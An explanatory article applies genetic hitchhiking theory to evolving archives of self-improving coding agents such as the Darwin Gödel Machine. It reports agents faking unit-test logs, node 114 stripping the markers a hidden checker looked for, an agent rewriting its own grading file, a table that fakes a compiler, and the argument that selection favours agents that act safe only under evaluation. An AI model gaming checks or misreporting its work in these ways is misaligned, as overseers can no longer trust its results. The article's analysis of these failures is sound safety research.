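# Hitchhiking of unselected behaviours in evolving populations of self-improving AI agents

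## How an archive of self-improving agents works, and what hitchhiking means

An AI agent is a language model plus a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The harness determines what the model reads, which programs it can run and what happens to its answers. Some agents can edit their own harness, and since 2025 several research groups have used this ability to evolve agents. Their systems keep an archive of agent versions and pick parents from it according to their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Each parent writes a changed version of itself, which the system scores and adds to the archive. After a few dozen rounds, the best agents in the archive solve far more tasks than the first one did.

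A benchmark score measures only a small part of what an agent does. On a programming benchmark, it is the share of tasks the agent solves. The agent also writes logs, describes its own work and touches files it doesn't need to, and much of this neither raises nor lowers the score. Such behaviour might still become common in the archive because agents inherit it along with changes that do raise the score. Population geneticists call this effect hitchhiking when it occurs in living things.

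In an invented example, an agent has an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files. It rewrites its own code to add a tool that can replace a few lines at a time. The same edit adds a line to the part of the harness that reports on finished work. After every task, this line prints that all unit tests passed, whether or not the agent ran any. The benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code and doesn't grade the report. With the new editing tool, the agent solves 30 of 100 tasks instead of 20, so the system picks it as a parent more often. Each child starts as a complete copy of the agent, including the added line. After twenty rounds, the line may be in half the archive even though it never raised an agent's score.

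The process did not reward false reports in this case, but someone who found the line there could easily conclude that it had, and so choose the wrong repair. Deleting the line does not lower the agent's score, and no selection pressure brings it back. If the grader had read the write-up and given credit for it, deleting the line would lower the score, and the next agent to reinvent the trick would again have more children than its rivals. The grading itself would then have to be fixed. Counting how many agents carry the line does not distinguish between the two cases.

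### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) set the pattern for archives of self-improving agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built it at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The DGM tests rewrites on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. Its seed agent, from which all others in a run descend, was deliberately simple. It consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a tool for shell commands, and an editing tool that could only show or overwrite entire files.

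At the start of each cycle, the program draws parents at random from the archive. An agent's odds of being chosen rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the faulty solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, with nothing specific to the failed task, and it writes the proposal in the form of a GitHub issue.

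The parent now gets this issue as an ordinary programming job, except that the code to change is its own. The designers chose coding as the domain because the benchmark then measures roughly the skill an agent needs to write its next edit, so an agent that scores better should also be better at producing children.

Scoring goes in stages because full evaluations are expensive. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, every child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. Those that pass attempt another 50. Children that solve more than 40% of these 60 and rank among the archive's top two attempt 140 more. The program stores every child that compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score, and discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met that condition.

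One ancestor of the best SWE-bench agent added a check for whether a proposed solution was empty or changed only test files. To make use of the check, the same edit added a loop that allows up to three attempts, a command that resets the repository between attempts, and a sentence in the prompt telling the model why the earlier attempts had failed. Nothing about the edit is suspicious, but a programmer could have made these changes separately, and the benchmark gave one score for all of them together. If one of the changes had been useless, or had done something odd in cases the tests don't cover, nobody could have told from the score.

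Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. When each new agent had to build on the most recent working one, with no archive to go back to, the best score was 23.0%. When the unimproved seed agent wrote all the edits, the best score was 39.0%. Both the stored variety and the inherited editing skill seem to matter, although these comparisons are between single runs.

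In that run's family tree, many later innovations build on one agent, node 24, so whatever else was in its code had an unusually good chance of hitchhiking into later agents. The final winner's ancestors also include two agents that scored worse than their parents. A change that does some harm can evidently occur in a winner's ancestry, provided later edits more than make up for it.

Later systems have scored well above 50%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which judges a parent by the record of its descendants, reached 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) gives 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified for GEA, which evolves agents in groups. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved an agent from 68.3% to 78.3% on a 60-task subset. In November 2026,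 *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reran the DGM and HGM with a newer model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The DGM rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, and HGM reached 88.3%. Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from the language models, since the seed agents in the last two papers already scored higher than the original DGM did at the end of its run.

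### What a child inherits

A DGM child inherits its parent's code, which includes the prompts, the tools and the workflow that connects them. The language model's weights stay frozen, and every agent in the archive calls the same model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats changes to the model and changes to the code around it as the two main routes to self-improvement, and describes the second as typically faster and easier to reverse. This reversibility lets an investigator remove one edit from an agent, run the agent again and see what changes, a procedure called a reversion test below.

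The rules that govern the process also stay outside the agent. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the DGM, the only heritable part of the improver is the parent's skill at carrying out an edit. The rule for choosing parents, the condition for entering the archive, the benchmark and the instructions to the diagnosing model stay the same in every cycle. In the successor to the DGM that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hyperagents*, the procedure that decides what to improve is also part of the editable program, so children inherit changes to it. The rule for choosing parents and the scoring stayed fixed in the main experiments.

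A habit that comes entirely from the frozen model can't hitchhike, because the seed agent and all its descendants have it to the same degree. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one DGM agent produced a log of passing unit tests that it had never run. A behaviour like that can hitchhike if some inherited prompt or tool makes false logs more frequent than they were in the seed agent, since that difference is heritable and can spread. If the rate is the same in every agent, the behaviour comes from the language model and not from the archive.

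The developers, Zhang and colleagues, warn that the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if benchmarks fail to capture properties such as safety, though they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they examined. Their warning does not identify a mechanism, but the vocabulary of genetics can help describe one.

### A passenger in a selective sweep

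A mutation is a change in an organism's hereditary material, and inheritance is the copying of that material, mutations included, into offspring. Fitness is an organism's expected number of offspring, so strength and health matter only where they affect reproduction. A mutation is neutral if it leaves fitness unchanged. On its own, a neutral mutation becomes more or less common only through chance in which individuals reproduce, which geneticists call drift.

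Mutations on the same stretch of DNA tend to pass to offspring together, which is called linkage. Sexual reproduction weakens linkage because each child receives a reshuffled mixture of its parents' genes, a process called recombination. A bacterium that reproduces by dividing copies its whole genome, so linkage is complete.

Suppose that one cell among 1,000 bacteria acquires a mutation that gives it 10% more offspring per generation than its neighbours, and that the same cell happens to carry a neutral mutation that no other cell has. If p is the share of cells with the helpful mutation and s its advantage (here 0.1), the share one generation later is

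p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers thus grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. If the new lineage does not die out by chance early on, it makes up half the population after about 73 generations and 99% after about 121. This kind of rise is called a selective sweep. The neutral mutation, called the passenger, is in exactly the same cells as the helpful mutation, called the driver, so its share follows the same curve even though it has no effect on fitness.

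A harmful passenger can still spread if the pair's net effect is an advantage. If the passenger reduces its carriers' 10% advantage by 2 percentage points, s falls to 0.08 and the pair still takes over, but it needs about 90 generations to reach half the population instead of 73.

John Maynard Smith and John Haigh named hitchhiking in 1974. It can also happen without DNA, and in the 1990s researchers saw it in genetic algorithms, which are programs that evolve strings of bits. On one test problem, a string earned points for each complete block of ones. Once a string completed a block, its copies filled the population, and they also carried the useless zeros from elsewhere in the string. Those zeros then made the other blocks harder to find.

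### The same terms in the archive

Developers of self-improving agents already describe them in genetic terms. Zhang and colleagues call the DGM's code edits mutations. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues treat an agent's source code as its genotype and its results on tasks as its phenotype, or observable outcome. They also note that a bad self-edit can persist in later descendants.

| Term in genetics | Counterpart in an archive of agents |
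|---|---|
| Genome | The agent's code |
| Mutation | An edit that turns a parent into a child |
| Inheritance | The child starts from a copy of its parent's code |
| Fitness | The agent's expected number of children, which follows mainly from its measured score |
| Neutral trait | A behaviour that leaves the score, and so the chance of becoming a parent, unchanged |
| Linkage | The tendency of two edits to pass to children together; it is complete when a child copies its whole parent |
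| Driver | An edit or trait that itself raises the score and so causes its carriers to become parents |
| Passenger | An inherited edit or trait that does not itself raise the score |
| Selective sweep | One agent and its descendants (its clade) come to supply most of the new parents |

In the invented example, the better editor is the driver and the false line is the passenger. The line's spread counts as hitchhiking because the editor causes agents with the line to have more children.

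A driver here is anything that raises the measured score, even if it does nothing else of value. When Ren and colleagues evolved DGM agents on SWE-bench Pro, the agents gained an average of 26.7 points on that benchmark but scored slightly worse than the seed agent on two other coding benchmarks, by 0.7 and 1.3 points. Whatever produced the gain on Pro was still a driver. Conversely, a passenger might be something that people would welcome, such as clearer comments in the code.

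### Where the mapping is loose

Biological mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, but a language model edits an agent to fix a diagnosed problem, so helpful edits are much more common than helpful mutations. The model may also tend to write the same unwanted line into several unrelated lineages, which would make the line common without any hitchhiking.

The purpose behind an edit should not be given too much weight, though, because an edit meant to improve an agent can still damage it. Almost half of the DGM's children could no longer edit code properly. Ren and colleagues, whose system ELITE writes several alternative edits to one parent before combining them, later scored seven such edits from a single step. All seven were attempts at improvement. Six of the resulting agents solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, but the seventh solved 3.3%. The model's purpose also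 concerns the feature it set out to add, and need not extend to every line it wrote along the way.

A second difference is that the DGM never deletes a stored agent. In the bacterial sweep, the carriers crowd out everyone else, but in the archive the seed agent remains available as a parent until the end. The DGM's archive on SWE-bench ended with 42 members, including the seed. If a line of code had first appeared in the tenth member, and every later member had descended from that one and kept the line, it would have ended up in 33 of the 42, or 79%, and could not have reached 100%. A trait's share of the whole archive therefore understates a sweep, and its share among recently chosen parents is a better measure.

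Other designs are more like the bacteria. Darzi and colleagues' method keeps only the four best-scoring agents. AIDE², a self-rewriting research agent described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), normally edits only the best version found so far. In such a system, once a rewrite becomes the best version, each of its passengers passes to all later agents of that line unless an edit happens to remove it.

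The runs are also very short. The bacterial driver needed 73 generations to reach half of its population, while the whole DGM run produced 80 children, many of them siblings or cousins, and AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days. With so few events, one or two lucky draws can make a trait common. Scores are also noisy. An agent whose true success rate is 40% will quite often score six points too high or too low on a sample of 60 tasks, and the program chooses parents by their measured scores. The equations of population genetics can still indicate whether a trait should become more or less common and what would speed up the change, but it seems unwise to expect them to predict its share in any single archive.

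AIDE² also reports a trait that changed along a lineage even though it was not part of the grade. Srikanth and colleagues tested the evolved agents for reward hacking (raising a task's visible score without doing the task better) on a family of tasks not used for selection. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, below the 39% of an agent built by human engineers. An unscored trait can therefore change substantially in a few accepted steps, in this case for the better.

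The decline may not be hitchhiking, however. The system graded each candidate on data it never saw while working, so an agent that gamed the visible score could well have done worse on the hidden one. Selection would then have worked indirectly against reward hacking. The decline might equally be a side effect of the same changes that raised the grade, or it might have come from separate lines in the accepted rewrites that happened to discourage cheating. The two percentages are consistent with all three explanations, and only the last would count as hitchhiking.

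## Five ways a behaviour can become common

The fall in AIDE²'s reward hacking has several possible explanations, and a rise would have had just as many. In general, a behaviour can become common in an archive in five ways:

- Direct selection: the behaviour itself raises the score, so agents that have it become parents more often.
- Linkage: its carriers become parents more often because of a different edit, which they inherited together with it.
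- Pleiotropy: a single edit both raises the score and causes the behaviour.
- Drift: its carriers become parents more often by luck.
- Biased mutation: the proposer, meaning the language model that writes the edits, keeps producing the behaviour in separate lineages.

In genetics, hitchhiking works through linkage. Counting the agents that carry a behaviour can't show which of the five routes made it common, so telling the routes apart has to start with defining what makes a behaviour unselected.

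### Selection for a property and selection of its carriers

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, a closed tube with several shelves across it. Each shelf has smaller holes than the one above. The tube contains balls of several sizes. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only green balls reach the bottom.

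In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom. The selection is *for* small size, because size determines which balls fit through the holes. Repainting the balls would not change which ones fall, but filing down a large red ball would let it through.

In an archive, the rule for choosing parents corresponds to the shelves, and an agent's measured score corresponds to a ball's size. A behaviour is unselected if it does not help its carriers become parents, even if every parent has it. Deleting such a behaviour would not change an agent's chance of becoming a parent, just as repainting a ball would not change how the shelves sort it.

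A behaviour can therefore be selected even if nobody intended it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One of its four categories covers fitness functions that measured something other than what the researcher had in mind. Nobody wanted the resulting solutions, but they spread because the feature the researchers disliked raised their scores, so that feature was not a passenger.

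### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait's value in one agent. It can be 1 or 0, for whether the agent has a certain line of code, or a rate, such as the share of tasks on which the agent makes a false report. The number of children an agent has is w, and w̄ is the average of w over all agents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to have more children. Δz is the average value among an agent's children minus the agent's own value, so it is zero when children copy their parent exactly. E is the average over all agents. Multiplying Δz by w gives more weight to changes in large families.

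The equation compares a group of possible parents with their children. In an archive that never deletes anything, it applies to each such group and not to the archive as a whole.

Suppose there are four agents. Some have the useful editing tool from the earlier example, and some have the line that always reports that tests pass. The grader ignores these reports.

| Agent | New editing tool | False line (z) | Children (w) |
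|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 3 |
| B | yes | 1 | 3 |
| C | yes | 0 | 3 |
| D | no | 0 | 1 |

The mean of z is 0.5 and the mean of w is 2.5. The covariance is the mean of wz minus the product of the two means, or 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. Dividing this by the mean of w gives 0.1. If every child is an exact copy, the second term is zero and the line's share rises from 50% to 60%. Counting the children directly gives the same share, since six of the ten come from A or B.

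The line did not cause this, since C lacks it and has as many children as A and B. The covariance is positive only because D, the only agent without the tool, also happens to lack the line.

Quite different causes could produce the same two columns of numbers. If the grader did give credit for the reports, A and B might have had their children because of the line, and C because of the tool. Or the version of the tool in A and B might itself generate the false reports, while C has a version that does not. Or all four agents might be equally good, and the difference due to chance. If each of the ten children were equally likely to come from any of the four, A and B would together have six or more of them about 38% of the time. The covariance is 0.25 in all these cases. Price's equation cannot identify the cause because it is true by arithmetic for any population.

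Luck affects the covariance because w counts the children an agent actually had, not the number it was expected to have. A covariance calculated from a real archive therefore always mixes selection with drift, and in a short run drift may account for a large share of it.

The second term covers changes made during copying. If the proposer writes the false line into one of C's three children, Δz for C is 1/3, the second term is 0.1, and the line's share rises to 70%. If it also deletes the line from two of A's children, the second term becomes −0.1 and the share stays at 50%. A trait's share can therefore stay the same even when its carriers have more than their share of children. This term is easier to interpret than the covariance, because comparing each child's code with its parent's shows which carriers inherited the line and which acquired it.

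### An example of each route

In direct selection, the scoring itself favours the behaviour. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs and scores them with a function that the user supplies and the system cannot edit. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. One mathematician found that a program had defined its own kind of list, in which "length" meant something new. A scoring function that relies on the length of a list would give such a program a high score for no real achievement. The trick would also raise the score of an agent whose inherited prompt encouraged it, so that agent would have more children.

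The DGM contains a possible example of linkage, and a harmless one. The edit that produced node 24, the ancestor of many later innovations, replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with one that swaps a specific piece of text. The same edit added a 65-line file of tests for the new tool. These tests probably had no effect on the score, because the benchmark grades an agent's solutions to other people's programming problems. Every child of node 24 still started with a copy of the test file.

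A possible case of pleiotropy involves the length of the model's input. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in their agents, tended to invent tool calls when its input was very long. An edit that keeps the full record of an agent's earlier attempts in view might help the agent solve more tasks, but it might also make the agent invent tool calls more often. No separate line of code causes the invented calls, so nobody could delete them without affecting the improvement. This differs from linkage in a way that matters in practice, because recombination or a careful programmer can separate two edits but not two effects of one edit.

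Drift needs only noisy scores and few parents. Of two equally good siblings, the one with the luckier score is more likely to become a parent. If it also leaves temporary files behind, that habit spreads. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve also had trouble recognising luck in its programs, and one told Bäuerle and colleagues of being unable to tell a lucky configuration from a new strategy.

The example of biased mutation comes from *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which evolves several agents side by side. Before the proposer diagnoses one agent, it is shown its diagnoses of the others in that round and told to choose something else. Without this step, the paper reports, a round produces five copies of the same child. A keyword count over 134 of the evolved versions also linked 78% to changes in how the agent builds and checks code. The count is crude, but it shows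 how often a proposer may return to the same idea. An unwanted habit that tends to come with that idea could appear independently in many lineages.

The five routes call for different repairs:

| Route | Part of the Price equation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct selection | Covariance | Change the scoring; otherwise the behaviour will pay again when it reappears |
| Linkage | Covariance | Delete the passenger and keep the driver |
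| Pleiotropy | Covariance | Redesign the edit that has both effects |
| Drift | Covariance | Delete the behaviour; nothing in the scoring favours its return |
| Biased mutation | Second term | Change the proposer's instructions or filter its edits |

Real cases can combine several routes. For example, the proposer might write the same line into three lineages, and linkage might then spread it within the most successful one.

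### The DGM's hallucination experiment

The best-known case of misbehaviour in an archive of self-improving agents comes from a side experiment with the DGM. It involved both false tool reports and tampering with an evaluation, but neither is an example of hitchhiking.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the DGM could stop its agents from inventing tool calls. In their example, the model called no tool but wrote out a command to run a set of database tests, followed by results showing that all six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained why such a short time was to be expected.

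For this experiment they kept the DGM's usual procedure but changed the scoring. They gave each agent only three tasks from SWE-bench, reasoning that an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of invented tool calls. If the log was clean, it could earn up to one more if the model had used tools in all of its calls. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

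To detect invented calls, the harness added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. A hidden checking function then searched the model's text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating the record of a tool call. The agents could not see this function while they edited themselves, and their instructions were to leave the markers alone. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents gamed the measure more often when they could see the function.

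The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two notable agents. Node 96 scored 1.67, or five of the six available points. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried various remedies, such as removing a reported tool call from the output when no tool had run. Node 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The decisive edit switched the record of tool calls to a format without the markers that the checking function looked for, so the function found nothing and the agent received full marks without solving the underlying problem.

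This is direct selection, because the checking function rewarded text without markers, much as the shelves in Sober's toy let through anything small. An agent could satisfy the function by no longer inventing tool calls or by dropping the markers, and the second route was shorter. Dropping the markers raised the score by itself, so the edit was a driver and did not need another improvement to carry it. Putting them back would presumably lower the score, since the false reports would be detectable again.

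This classification doesn't depend on whether the model meant to cheat. The comments in the edit describe a move to a structured format, which is a common kind of tidying in programming. The DGM chooses parents by score, so edits with the same score have the same chance of spreading, whatever the intent behind them.

The false tool reports existed before the run began, since they were the reason for the experiment, and Zhang and colleagues trace them to the way Claude handles long inputs. A behaviour that the shared model produces equally in every agent cannot hitchhike, because in the Price equation, if z is the same for every agent, its covariance with w is zero. The rate of false reports could still evolve if agents inherited differences in it, but the scoring in this experiment was designed to select against false reports.

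Whether an edit is a driver or a passenger also depends on the score in use. Suppose someone used node 114 to seed a new run that counted only solved programming tasks. The missing markers would probably not affect the score. If another edit gave one of node 114's descendants an advantage over competitors that still had the markers, the tampering from the first run would become a passenger in the second and could spread without still being rewarded.

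### Tampering in other searches

Other studies also suggest that exploits of an evaluation usually spread because they score well. In the AlphaEvolve study, Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. Before each experiment, a separate AI reviewer checked the setup for known loopholes. This helped, but the search still often found others.

Yu and colleagues ran the DGM on SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent must complete code from real C and C++ projects without leaving a known security flaw in it. The score combined correctness and security. Several children had hard-coded assumptions about the search tasks' particular flaws into their harnesses. One treated every task as the same kind of illegal memory read in the same text-decoding routine. Another contained a ready-made series of fixes for illegal memory writes. These assumptions were right often enough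 on the 30 search tasks that the DGM accepted the children.

The gains did not carry over to other tasks. On the search tasks, the share of secure solutions rose from 56.7% to 76.7%, but on 30 tasks with unfamiliar types of crash it was 46.7% both before and after evolution. Each of those 30 tasks is worth more than three points, so the exact figure of zero change deserves little weight, even as an average of three runs. The contrast with a 20-point gain is still hard to attribute to noise. Hard-coding of this kind is closer to cramming for an exam than to altering the marks, but it has the same cause as node 114's success, because in both cases the behaviour itself raised the measured score.

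Yu and colleagues also removed the protections on their scoring files as a test. The agent edited the file that graded it, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Such an edit is a very direct driver because it raises the score itself.

A third result is less clear-cut. In one variant with the protections in place, the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the system accepted any child that passed at least as many functional tests as before. The search reached perfect scores for function and security, yet the agents wrote insecure code. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, but that rule used only functional tests, so it cannot on its own have favoured a better security score. The proposer may have been largely responsible, by writing edits that made the security errors go away. In that case, the misleading security score owed more to biased mutation than to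 selection.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest example of a choice between a real solution and a fake one. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined the same features. One task was to write a C compiler. During the search, the agent produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table, and the difference in visible score is enough to explain the choice, because both candidates came from the same run and the same model.

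Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and hidden results at each step of the search. The typical gap never closed, and the gap in the worst tenth of cases often grew. One would expect this if the search were selecting for whatever passes the visible tests. A longer search finds more real improvements, but it also has more chances to find a shortcut and keep it.

Deliberate exploits such as the table were rare, and poor design was the more common failure. On a database task, agents often wrote separate pieces of code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces could not work together. This flaw earned no points itself, but it came with code that was selected for passing the single-feature tests. This resembles pleiotropy more than tampering, or perhaps biased mutation if the model simply tends to write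 separate pieces first. A large gap between visible and hidden scores is therefore weak evidence of selection for cheating unless someone has inspected the programs. These searches also evolved programs for a single task, whereas an agent's habits can affect every later task.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect selection for deceptive behaviour. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that really safe variants lose capability and that evaluators reject openly unsafe ones, so selection favours variants that behave safely only during evaluation. The argument requires that safety reduces capability, that the evaluation tests for safety, and that the proposer produces deceptive variants. The main DGM runs did not meet the second condition because they did not score safety. The hallucination experiment did test for a kind of honesty, and node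 114's score of 2.0 against node 96's 1.67 fits the predicted order, but one pair of agents is very little evidence. If the argument is right, looking safe is a driver, so it spreads by direct selection rather than by hitchhiking.

### What a case must show to count as hitchhiking

The first step is to establish that the behaviour is heritable and does not simply come from the shared model. The false tool reports in the DGM do not meet this condition.

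The behaviour must also not raise the score under the rules that applied while it spread. This excludes node 114's missing markers and the hard-coded fixes on SecRepoBench, but not behaviour that lowers the score a little. A behaviour does not qualify just because the designers never meant to reward it, since they did not mean to reward missing markers either.

Hitchhiking also requires a driver, which is an identifiable edit in the same agents that raised their score and so gave them more children. If the advantage came from lucky scores or lucky draws, the behaviour spread by drift. The driver and the passenger must be separate edits, at least in principle, or the case is pleiotropy. Finally, most carriers must have inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, rather than the proposer having written it afresh in each lineage.

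By these standards, the test file that came with node 24's editing tool is a better candidate for hitchhiking than any of the dramatic cases. It arrived with a useful change, it is separate from that change, and the benchmark did not grade it. But a descendant might run those tests while editing its own code and so produce fewer broken children. The file would then affect fitness in a way that cannot be seen from the benchmark score alone.

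A more worrying candidate comes from Yu and colleagues' comparison with another method, which rewrites the whole harness at once. When they scored this method's agents only on whether their code worked, the share of secure solutions on unfamiliar tasks fell by 3.4 percentage points on SecRepoBench and 7.1 on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications. Hitchhiking could produce this kind of change, because security was not part of the score. But the falls amount to about one task in 30 and two in 28, and nobody has tied them to a particular inherited edit. Drift, measurement error or a side effect of the functional improvements could also explain them.

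## What linkage does when an agent is copied whole

Most of the theory of hitchhiking concerns organisms that reshuffle their genes, but it also covers agents that copy their whole parent, where linkage is complete. The results for these agents are less worrying than one might expect when passengers are harmless, but more worrying when they are slightly harmful.

### A neutral variant beside a spreading gene

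Drift removes neutral variation more slowly in large populations, so species with many members should be far more varied than species with few. Hitchhiking theory began as an attempt to explain why surveys of enzymes found surprisingly little difference. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, asked whether beneficial genes might remove nearby neutral variation as they spread. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, traces the term "hitch-hiking" to a 1967 paper by Kojima and Schaffer, whose model had selection acting on both genes.

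In the simplest version of the 1974 model, each of N individuals has one chromosome, which can vary at two places. At one place, a new variant B appears in a single individual and multiplies its expected number of offspring by 1 + s. At the other place, two neutral variants, A and a, are already common, and the first carrier of B happens to have a. If offspring always inherited the variants at both places together, every carrier of B would also have a, and A would disappear once B had taken over.

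Recombination can save A. Let c be the probability that a chromosome gets its two places from different parents. Write Q for the share of A among chromosomes with B, and R for its share among chromosomes without B. Q starts at zero and R at some value R₀. After n generations, the difference between them is

R − Q = R₀(1 − c)ⁿ.

How far Q rises depends on how long B takes to spread. B needs roughly (ln N)/s generations to become common. For most of that time it is rare, so its carriers mate almost entirely with non-carriers, and each generation a fraction c of the B chromosomes gets a new neighbour. Multiplying the two gives the approximate final share of A:

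Q / R₀ ≈ (c/s) ln N.

For a population of 100 and a 10% advantage, Maynard Smith and Haigh's exact calculation gives A 13% of its former share when c is 0.3% and about half when c is 1.5%. The approximation gives 69% in the second case, and it is accurate only when the result is small. If c is zero, A disappears whatever the size of the advantage.

Charlesworth points out that bacterial geneticists already knew hitchhiking without recombination as "periodic selection". In 1951 they had reported sudden changes in the frequency of neutral markers in their cultures, which happened when a beneficial mutation spread through the population.

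An agent that copies its whole parent also has c equal to zero. If the descendants of an agent carrying a driver replace all the others, any harmless feature that agent lacked disappears. The distance between two edits in the code doesn't affect their linkage, although the distance between two genes on a chromosome strongly affects theirs. A line in the logging module is therefore linked to a new editing tool as tightly as a line inside the tool. A stronger driver only makes the replacement faster. Some archives, however, build children from several agents, which raises c above zero.

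### Why neutral passengers do not accumulate faster

Selection for capability does not, on average, fill an archive with neutral passengers. Birky and Walsh (1988), in *Effects of linkage on rates of molecular evolution*, used simulations and a mathematical argument to study how often mutations become fixed, meaning that every member of the population has them. Complete linkage to beneficial or harmful mutations did not change the rate at which strictly neutral mutations became fixed.

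Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) set out a version of this argument. Suppose there are N agents and each gains μ new neutral edits per generation, for a total of Nμ. Eventually, all living agents will descend from just one of the N. A neutral edit doesn't affect which one, so the chance that it arose in that agent is 1/N. Neutral edits therefore become fixed at a rate of Nμ × 1/N = μ, which doesn't depend on population size or the strength of selection.

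For example, a population might have 100 agents, each with one harmless quirk that no other agent has. If one agent gains a driver and its descendants replace the rest, its quirk goes from 1% of the population to 100%, and the other 99 quirks disappear. The average share across the 100 quirks is 1% both before and after, and nobody could have predicted which quirk would spread by hitchhiking.

An archive that improves quickly should therefore collect no more neutral changes per generation than one that picks its parents at random. If the best agent contains a lot of pointless code, the likely reason is that the proposer writes a lot of it.

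Linkage changes how quirks are distributed across archives. Suppose the quirk is a line that makes an agent report tests it never ran. With free reshuffling and no drift, about 1% of the agents in every archive would have the line. With complete linkage and a full sweep, the line would disappear from 99 archives out of 100 and be in every agent of the remaining one. A developer who deploys one agent has the same 1% chance of deploying the line in both cases. But in the archive where the line spread, every improved agent has it, so the developer has no equally capable agent without it to use for comparison or as a replacement.

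Birky and Walsh's result also assumes that neutral mutations fall on winners and losers at random. This may not hold for agents, because a single edit can contain both the driver and the passenger. Suppose that half of a proposer's edits are long and half are short. Long edits contain a driver 10% of the time and a stray line 20% of the time, while short edits contain them 2% and 5% of the time. Within each length, drivers and stray lines occur independently. Stray lines are then in 12.5% of all edits but in 17.5% of the edits with a driver, so they spread more often than by chance. Real archives could also show the opposite, since a long edit has more chances to break an agent. The DGM's edit for empty solutions also added a retry loop, which shows that proposers do bundle changes.

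### A harmful passenger in numbers

In the same simulations, Birky and Walsh found that linkage makes harmful mutations more likely to become fixed and beneficial ones less likely. The effect on harmful mutations matters for archives because many unwanted behaviours probably put an agent at some disadvantage. For example, an agent that writes invented test results into its own record may waste some of its limited input length on them.

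A formula that Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the size of the effect. Yuzbashyan, Feigel and Morozov (2026), in *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities*, derive it again by a new route:

P = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

P is the probability that a variant eventually becomes fixed, N is the population size, p is the variant's present share and s is its advantage, which is negative for a harmful variant. A new variant has one carrier, so p is 1/N. As s approaches zero, P approaches p, which gives a neutral newcomer the 1/N chance from the previous argument. In a population of 100, the formula gives these probabilities:

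| What the first carrier has | Net advantage | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful trait alone | −3% | 0.00015 |
| Neutral trait alone | 0 | 0.01 |
| Driver with harmful trait | about +7% | 0.13 |
| Driver alone | +10% | 0.18 |

By itself, the harmful trait has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of spreading to the whole population, far less than a neutral trait. In an agent that also has a 10% driver, its chance is better than 1 in 8, about 850 times higher. The harmful trait does hold its carrier back, but it only lowers the driver's own chance from 0.18 to 0.13.

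Most drivers die out too, even without a passenger. When Maynard Smith and Haigh simulated populations of 200, a gene with a 10% advantage died out in 352 of 424 trials. Most such losses happen while the gene is still rare, when a few unlucky draws can eliminate it.

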